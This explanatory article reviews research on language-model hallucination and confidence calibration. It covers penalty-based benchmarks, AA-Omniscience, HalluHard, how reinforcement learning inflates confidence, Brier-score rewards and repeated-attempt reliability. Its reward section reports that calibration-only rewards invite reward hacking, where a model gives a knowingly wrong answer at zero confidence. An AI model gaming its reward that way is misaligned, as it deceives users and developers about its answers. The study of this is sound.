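When Kalai and colleagues added the marking rule to each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. They used a different procedure at zero, because abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized. The model picked the better of its two answers instead. Scores there rose by only one or two points, but the method no longer looked worse when judged by accuracy.

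Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on everything. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid these negative scores.

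These experiments changed the prompts but not the weights, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained models on open rubrics. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when it doesn't.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It then removed or rewrote those that were too easy or had more than one possible answer. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy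 Council case decided in 2020.

The model gets no web access or other tools. The testers tell it to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. This instruction is close to an open rubric, and it makes the test more favorable to cautious models than most benchmarks are. Another language model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch, then compares each reply with the reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The grader should mark 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect, and it records a reply such as "I don't know" as not attempted.

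If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and takes off one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that abstained on everything would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

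The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. Suppose two models are each 55% accurate, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%. Out of every 100 questions, each model fails to answer 45 correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of those 45, or about 27, and the second to 4%, or about 2. Their net scores are about 28 and 53. If neither gives partial answers, about one in three of the first model's answers is wrong, compared with about one in thirty of the second's.

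This rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as a share of all questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, says Google's model hallucinates at 4.2% "on factual questions", but also puts it among the models that get at least 45% of questions right. If both figures are correct, the model gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

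### Results from November 2025 to late 2026

At launch, only three models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table below combines the launch results with that of the latest leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The launch figures come from Jackson and colleagues, except for the hallucination rate of Claude 4.1 Opus, which comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The effort setting, listed where the source gives it, controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others using the formulas above, ignoring rounding.

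| Test version | Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31 | 4.8 |
| 1, November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39 | just above 0 |
| 1, November 2025 | GPT-5, high | 39% | 81% | about 49 | about −10 |
| 1, November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22 | about −6 |
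| 1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | 67 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the benchmark's launch, abstaining on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Those made up most of the benchmark, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 at high effort answered more than twice as many questions correctly but scored lower, because it gave wrong answers to about four-fifths of the rest instead of abstaining.

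There is less evidence for the months in between. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record for accuracy at 57% but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That would mean about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of about 19. The site doesn't give the model's effort setting, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table at maximum effort, with a setting that Artificial Analysis labels "Default Fallback". It gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but mainly because it answers more questions correctly. On the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it seems to give a wrong answer instead of declining about as often as the earlier model, or slightly more often.

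Two other models have the lowest hallucination rates listed by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both at 4%. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, or roughly 80% or higher. The newer models have different weights, so the rate fell because of how Google built them, not because a deployed model learned from its users to abstain. Press figures for Gemini 4 Carbon conflict, and some omit the effort setting, so readers can't tell which result those figures refer to.

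The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that leading models had largely mastered from version 1.1 in October 2026. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its net score is 40. If the testers remove 20 of the questions it got right, it has 40 right and 20 wrong out of 80, and its net score drops to 25, even though its answers to the remaining questions are the same. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is calculated only from questions the model did not get right. In practice the rate can change a little too, since some models had missed some of the removed questions.

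Most models score lower on version 1.1, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the improvement. The way the questions were chosen may have the opposite effect. Models from several labs were used to check that the questions were hard enough, so questions were chosen partly because models of that time failed them. This may have put those models at a disadvantage that later models didn't face.

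Memorised test questions probably don't explain much of the rise. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions, which developers could have used for training, and kept the rest private. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. If many developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored noticeably higher on them.

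### What a low hallucination rate leaves open

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a buyer also needs to know its accuracy. The third-lowest rate in the current table, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model than the Gemini models ahead of it. If a small model with that rate got 10% of the questions right, it would give about 7 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, so about two in five of its answers would be wrong.

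The best balance between them depends on how serious an error is. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, and the careful model in the earlier example, with 55 right answers and about 2 wrong ones per 100, scores 53. With a nine-point penalty and the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would drop to about −29 and the careful model to about 39. The careful model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 2.4 points, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants answers only when they are at least 70% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more if told about the higher penalty, though four other models didn't adjust enough in the SimpleQA experiment.

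The rate also depends on the instructions, as GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA showed. Models are told to be cautious in AA-Omniscience, so its results are a weaker guide to products whose instructions push the model to put helpfulness above everything else.

The questions are also harder than most of what people ask chatbots, so a model's error rate on everyday questions should be lower. But each test question has a single short answer, while a long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a model can't avoid all the doubtful ones by replying "I don't know" once.

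### Long answers, with and without web search

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations in *HalluHard*. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two replies, a second language model played the user and asked a follow-up question, so every conversation had three replies. The model being tested had to support its factual claims with citations.

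For the first three subjects, an automated judge took up to five claims from each reply and looked for the cited sources, reading whole web pages and PDFs where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said that its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and graded each reply as a whole.

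Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, the rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search. These rates are shares of claims, or of whole replies for programming, so they can't be compared with AA-Omniscience's rate, which is a share of the questions not answered correctly. They also include some true statements, because the judge counts a hallucination when a model states a fact correctly but cites the wrong paper for it. This makes the test particularly hard for a model without search.

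Search helped much more with some subjects than with others. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions and from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines. On legal cases it fell only from 44.8% to 33.0%, and on programming it rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2's rate halved on programming and rose slightly on legal cases.

Search was better at preventing invented references than at preventing false claims about real ones. On research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, but 29.5% of its claims still weren't supported by the source, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often found a paper but couldn't open the PDF, so they filled in details from a summary or from memory. They also found that GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude Opus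 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias, which may explain part of the gap.

Web search looks much more reliable when the questions are short. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and search, though about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong. Looking up one date or name is far easier than checking every detail in a long explanation. Search can also bring in errors from unreliable websites, as it did in the chatbots' voter guides.

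On the subjects that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later, probably because the model relied on its own earlier text. In programming, the hallucination rate fell as the follow-up questions became narrower. These errors build up within one conversation through the model's input and don't change its weights.

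More reasoning didn't always help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout. Higher effort led to longer answers with more claims and references, which gave the models more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. This fits the argument about rare birthdays, since a model may have seen an obscure title once or twice without retaining the details. A test made only of invented items would therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

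The automated judge also makes errors. In a check on about 120 claims, all from research questions, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. The annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. Judge errors could explain a difference of a few points between two models, but the drop from 60% to 30% is too large to explain this way.

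### Which known weaknesses have faded

The models tested in HalluHard already have successors, so its rates may be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on 2 November 2026, Queen and Zou of Stanford measured how quickly such results age. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to each effect and called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026.

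By this measure, 22 of the findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. One of the expired weaknesses was counting letters, which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong in 2025.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, although some models still did. Hallucinations in specialised subjects and invented names for software packages had only declined. This is roughly what we would expect from HalluHard, because the titles of papers appear in many places online, but the details inside them appear in few.

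A finding can be classified as expired even though the effect remains strong in some models, because the classification follows the trend across all 20. Queen and Zou also reused the original prompts. Developers may have trained their models on such well-known examples, and if so, a new question of the same kind could still trigger the effect.

Language models that act as judges tend to prefer their own output, which affects how far to trust these benchmarks. This is one of the three findings that were stronger in Queen and Zou's study than in the original. AA-Omniscience used a Gemini model as its grader at launch, and HalluHard used GPT-5-mini. The risk of bias seems small when a grader compares "24.8" with a reference answer, but it is larger when the grader has to decide whether a long document supports a claim.

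### Invented citations in court

Court records seem to indicate the opposite. Voss reports that an unnamed public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over filings with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

The tracker's total can only grow, and it depends on how many lawyers use AI, how carefully courts and opponents check, and how long cases take to come to light. This eightfold rise therefore doesn't show that models got worse at citing cases. Some of the lawyers may have used older or free models without search. Calculating an error rate would require the number of filings lawyers prepared with AI, which Voss doesn't give.

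The count does show that the number of errors can grow while the error rate falls. If a model invents citations a fifth as often but lawyers use it for ten times as many filings, the number of filings with invented citations doubles. Better search wouldn't remove every error of this kind either. Looking up the 15 cases would have shown that they didn't exist, but finding a false quotation from a real case requires someone to read the judgment.

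## How reinforcement learning changed GPT-4's confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 at the end of pretraining with GPT-4 after reinforcement learning, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. OpenAI recorded the probability that each version gave to the options A, B, C and D, grouped the options by probability, and calculated how often those in each group were right. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and accuracy across the groups, rose from 0.007 before reinforcement learning to 0.074 after it.

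GPT-4's average error of 7.4 points covers all four options, so it probably understates the problem for someone who sees only the chosen answer. Suppose a model gives its chosen answers a probability of 96% and they are right 86% of the time, a gap of 10 points. The other three options share the remaining 4% but include the right answer 14% of the time, so each is off by about 3.3 points. The average error over all four options is then 5 points, half the gap for the chosen answers. If GPT-4's errors followed the same pattern, its chosen answers would be off by about 15 points.

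OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning, and did much better after it on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But the probabilities it assigned to its answers became a worse guide to which ones were right. This happened before release, and GPT-4's weights did not change in response to its users afterwards.

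GPT-4's probabilities could still be useful. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. For the older GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Why a reward for right answers raises confidence

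Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B, and the training text gives A 70% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average pretraining loss on this question is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Suppose that in the training data a passage is followed by one word 70% of the time and by another word 30% of the time, and that the model gives the first word probability q and the second 1 − q. The average pretraining loss is then −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The loss is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, so pretraining pushes the model's probability towards the word's true share.

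Now suppose that A is right 70% of the time, and that reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that answers A with probability q earns, on average,

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time. A model that learns this policy will give A a probability of nearly 100% but be right only 70% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which can stop the probabilities from reaching 100%.

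Training on human approval can have a similar effect. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. Reward models tend to give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whatever their quality. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can make models overstate their confidence more, and that models are often more overconfident afterwards.

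*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base model Mistral-7B with two other models from the same family. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which fits a model to sample answers using the same kind of loss as pretraining. The other had then also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The base and fine-tuned models were fairly well calibrated, but the preference-trained model was not. This suggests that the change in loss caused the poor calibration, since post-training with the original kind of loss did much less damage.

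*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning made its confidence well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and preference training made its calibration worse. The model was already poorly calibrated before these experiments. On one group of yes/no questions, its average confidence was 94% and its accuracy was 55%. Both papers tested small models, so they support the explanation for GPT-4 only indirectly.

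### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

OpenAI's test used token probabilities, which work well for multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is a single letter. In free text, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a low probability can reflect uncertainty about the wording instead of the fact. A reasoning model has often settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different answer.

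Testers can also ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. This would have caught DeepSeek-V3's birthday guesses, which were all different, but it would have helped less with the model's letter count, where at least five of the ten trials gave the same wrong number. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that such checks cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong. They also take more computation, because the model has to answer every question several times.

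The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage or have it choose from a list of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%. In principle, a stated figure can reflect doubts that the other two methods miss, such as a suspicion that the question has a false premise. But the figure is also generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research that reached a similar view.

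Outsiders can compute all three measures for a model whose weights are public. With a closed model, the company decides whether customers can see token probabilities, and customers often receive only text. They can still repeat a question or ask the model for a percentage, so much of the recent research on commercial models relies on these two methods.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Small models tend to state nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that when instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights are simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, more than 90% of their replies are at or near the maximum. It also found that the spread of the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

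*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured models' stated confidence and the probability they gave to their answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models answered 16–29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25–60 points higher than the average probability they gave to their answers. Rewording the request for a percentage made little difference for four of the five models. These models were far weaker than the best ones available in 2026, and their overconfidence varied with the task, so the gap may differ for stronger models or easier questions.

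A model can also be overconfident by stating a mere possibility as fact. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 150 prompts that called for a definite conclusion and 300 that called for an uncertain one. The model answered all of the first group correctly but only 206 (68.7%) of the second. Of the 94 incorrect replies, 33 stated a possibility as fact, 44 listed all the candidates, and 17 repeated the conditions the model had been given. On this test, then, about 11% of the replies to the uncertain prompts were overconfident, roughly a third of the 31% that were incorrect.

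*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano to label texts. When the models rated edited headlines for humour, the expected calibration error of their stated confidence was 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano. When they rated how much control a text expressed, the errors were 0.62 and 0.45. These labels depend on human judgement, so the results may not apply to questions with a clear factual answer.

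Most people judge a chatbot's confidence from how it words an answer, rather than by asking for a percentage. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the charity Full Fact's 2026 chatbot benchmark, examines such written answers. Over ten weeks, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

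Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differed between its four nations, a problem that a caveat would have fixed. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

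With one answer a day, each chatbot would have produced 1,540 answers, but to only 22 questions. The benchmark is therefore better for checking whether answers are stable than for estimating how often chatbots are wrong about British public life. When an answer changes, the benchmark alone can't show whether the cause was random sampling, a new web page or a new model version.

### Rewarding honest confidence with the Brier score

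If a reward for right answers encourages overconfidence, developers could reward accurate confidence as well. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a suitable score for weather forecasts in 1950. Let q be the stated confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is

(q − a)²

and lower is better. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

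p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. A model therefore gets the lowest expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

A developer can't use the Brier score as the only reward, though. A model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration were open to this kind of reward hacking. They propose adding a point for a right answer, which gives

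reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 point, and a wrong answer at 100% loses 1. If the model's stated confidence equals its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and giving a confidence that matches its chance of being right.

Some scores that reward honest confidence can still favor deliberately wrong answers. If we replace the Brier score with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, honestly reported at 30% confidence, earns about −0.31 points on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero, which is more. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.09 on average and is the better choice. The reward with the Brier score gives users a stated confidence they can compare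 with their own target, but it doesn't teach a model to abstain, because even a poor guess earns something on average.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a reader to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. They compared it with a model trained only to answer correctly, and with that second model plus a separate network trained to estimate confidence. They also tested all three on six other question sets covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

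| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with separate confidence network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on right answers seems to have stated a confidence of about 100% almost every time. A model that always does this has a calibration error and an average Brier score equal to its share of wrong answers. This model got 37% of the questions wrong on HotpotQA and scored 0.37 on both measures, and it got 46% wrong on the other tasks and scored 0.46 on both. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's only because it answered more questions correctly.

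Adding the calibration reward almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement carried over only partly to the unfamiliar tasks. The error there was 0.21, about half the base model's, so stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 points on average. Damani and colleagues say that such errors are often still high in absolute terms. On the unfamiliar tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

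A second experiment, which trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave similar results. With a reward for right answers alone, the calibration error was 0.26 on mathematics and 0.49 on other subjects. The calibration reward reduced these to 0.10 and 0.25. Training the model on examples of careful uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning lowered the error on other subjects further, to 0.18, but also lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting may be the reason.

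The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the instruction lowered the error of the model trained only on right answers from 0.37 to just 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis step, and used fewer than half as many tokens.

Later researchers have built on this method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of a point for a right answer and a Brier penalty, but also draws on the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* instead trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched the agreement between its repeated answers. The paper reports that the method registered in advance failed, and that the researchers got it to work by changing it. The result needs a fresh test because they chose the changes after seeing the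 failure.

### Signals that models already carry

Some researchers think models already have good information about their own uncertainty, and the main problem is getting models to communicate it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, and could judge whether their own answers were right. Müller and colleagues accept this as evidence of usable internal signals, but note that a model's internal probabilities aren't automatically shown to the user.

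The HotpotQA experiment supports part of this view. Damani and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the model trained only to answer correctly, stated confidence scored 0.50, but the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for stated confidence after calibration training. The token probabilities were far too high overall, with a calibration error of 0.36, but they still ranked the answers fairly well.

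On the unfamiliar tasks, however, the score for token probabilities fell to 0.60, while the score for calibration training stayed at 0.68. A simple linear reading of the model's internal state scored only 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere. The model therefore contained information about its uncertainty before calibration training, but this was not always easy to extract. Training seems to have produced a signal that worked better on new questions.

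*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the cause of overconfidence inside instruction-tuned models. It identifies a small group of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right, and reports that adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. This suggests that models can compute something about the truth of an answer and then state a confidence that largely doesn't reflect it. The paper raises post-training as a possible cause, but it studied only instruction-tuned models, so it could not show that the components were absent before tuning.

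A user who can't change a model's weights can still correct its stated confidence, given enough questions with known answers. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the user can read "90%" as "60%". *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* used about 1,000 labelled examples to reduce GPT-5-mini's calibration error on the humour ratings from 0.33 to about 0.03. On the ratings of how much control a text expressed, three of the four correction methods reduced the error from 0.62 to about 0.01 or less. The fourth, which rescales all the confidences with a single number, left it at 0.35.

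Even after this correction, a model's stated confidence may do little to help a user judge a particular answer. GPT-5-mini's average Brier score on the ratings of control was about 0.13 after correction. A model that is right 15% of the time and states 15% confidence in every answer would score about the same (0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275), but its confidence would not distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

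## Humanity's First Exam and the difference between right once and right every time

When a model's confidence doesn't show which of its answers are wrong, a user can leave it unchecked only on tasks it gets right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how close current models come to this on easy questions. Google DeepMind released the benchmark, which has 544 questions, in November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

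The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that test the same skill with different names, layouts or details, so the right answers can differ. Images appear in 79 families, and the other 57 are text only. Kelly and colleagues gave every question to 18 models six times, without web search or other tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the 58,752 answers. The models did not learn between attempts, so a model's six answers to the same question differ only through random sampling.

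### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The variants had to pass a similar test. Four people then answered each original question with pen and paper, and if fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped the whole family, meaning the question and its variants. They dropped another 115 families after finding problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers.

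Because of this selection, the models' error rates are probably much higher than on ordinary easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the question writers had finished, so the writers could not have targeted them, but new models may share weaknesses with older ones. Google DeepMind is extending the benchmark in the same way. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a contest open until 15 December offers $50,000 in merchandise for everyday questions that models still get wrong.

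People got 90.8% of the final original questions right, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on single attempts at the full set. Nobody tested whether people are consistent. A person with an independent 9.2% chance of a wrong answer on each question would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, so the benchmark gives no reason to think that people are more reliable than the best models.

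### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Let n be the number of attempts at a question, here six, and c the number that are right. The usual score is pass@1, which is c/n. The other two scores imagine picking k of the n attempts at random, without picking any attempt twice. The chance that at least one of them is right is pass@k, and the chance that all of them are right is pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

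pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Kelly and colleagues use k = 4. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six, and if one of the six was wrong, five of those 15 choices leave it out. A model that is right five times out of six therefore has a pass@1 of 83%, a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of 33%.

For a whole family, they multiply across its four questions:

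family pass^4 = Π pass^4

family pass@4 = 1 − Π (1 − pass@4)

Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 answers, four to each of four questions, are right, and family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of them is. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right has a family pass^4 of only 33%.

### Results, and what independent errors would predict

The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. The table shows these five and two others, each at its highest effort setting. The last two columns are predictions calculated from the rounded scores. One assumes that each of the 16 answers fails independently at the model's average rate. The other uses the observed pass^4 for single questions and assumes independence only between the four questions in a family.

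| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4, observed | Predicted, all 16 answers independent | Predicted, four questions independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% | 70% |
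| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 8% |

With only 136 families, the margins of error are wide, about 4 points either way for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6 for Gemini 4 Carbon. But if all 16 answers failed independently, the top five would average about 60%, far below the 85.8% observed, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case, since its pass@4 is 97.9%, barely above its pass@1. It seems to fail about 11 questions nearly every time and get almost all the others right every time. Asking it the same question again would not reveal most of these errors.

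Rojas warns that a model that is right 96–98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a model with a 97% chance of success per step has less than a 50% chance of completing a 23-step task. If errors cluster, as they do here, more tasks will succeed, but repeating a failed task is less likely to help.

Errors on the questions within a family are close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 is 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if its errors were independent. If it failed because it lacked a skill, it should fail all four questions together, and its family pass^4 should be close to its pass^4 for single questions, 93.8%. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question. So a right answer about one picture of mugs is weak evidence that the model will be right about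 the next picture.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these tasks from inability, since family pass@4 is close to 100% for every model. But this measure is very lenient, because one right answer out of 16 is enough, even if the model always fails the other three questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes look more like a fixed inability to answer a few specific questions. The conclusion fits weaker models better. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed six times out of six, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

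### Why more reasoning helps less with pictures

About 73% of the wrong answers involved an error in visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of them and miscounted objects in 23%. Claude Fable 5.2, which assigned these causes, was one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed a similar share, 72%, to visual errors.

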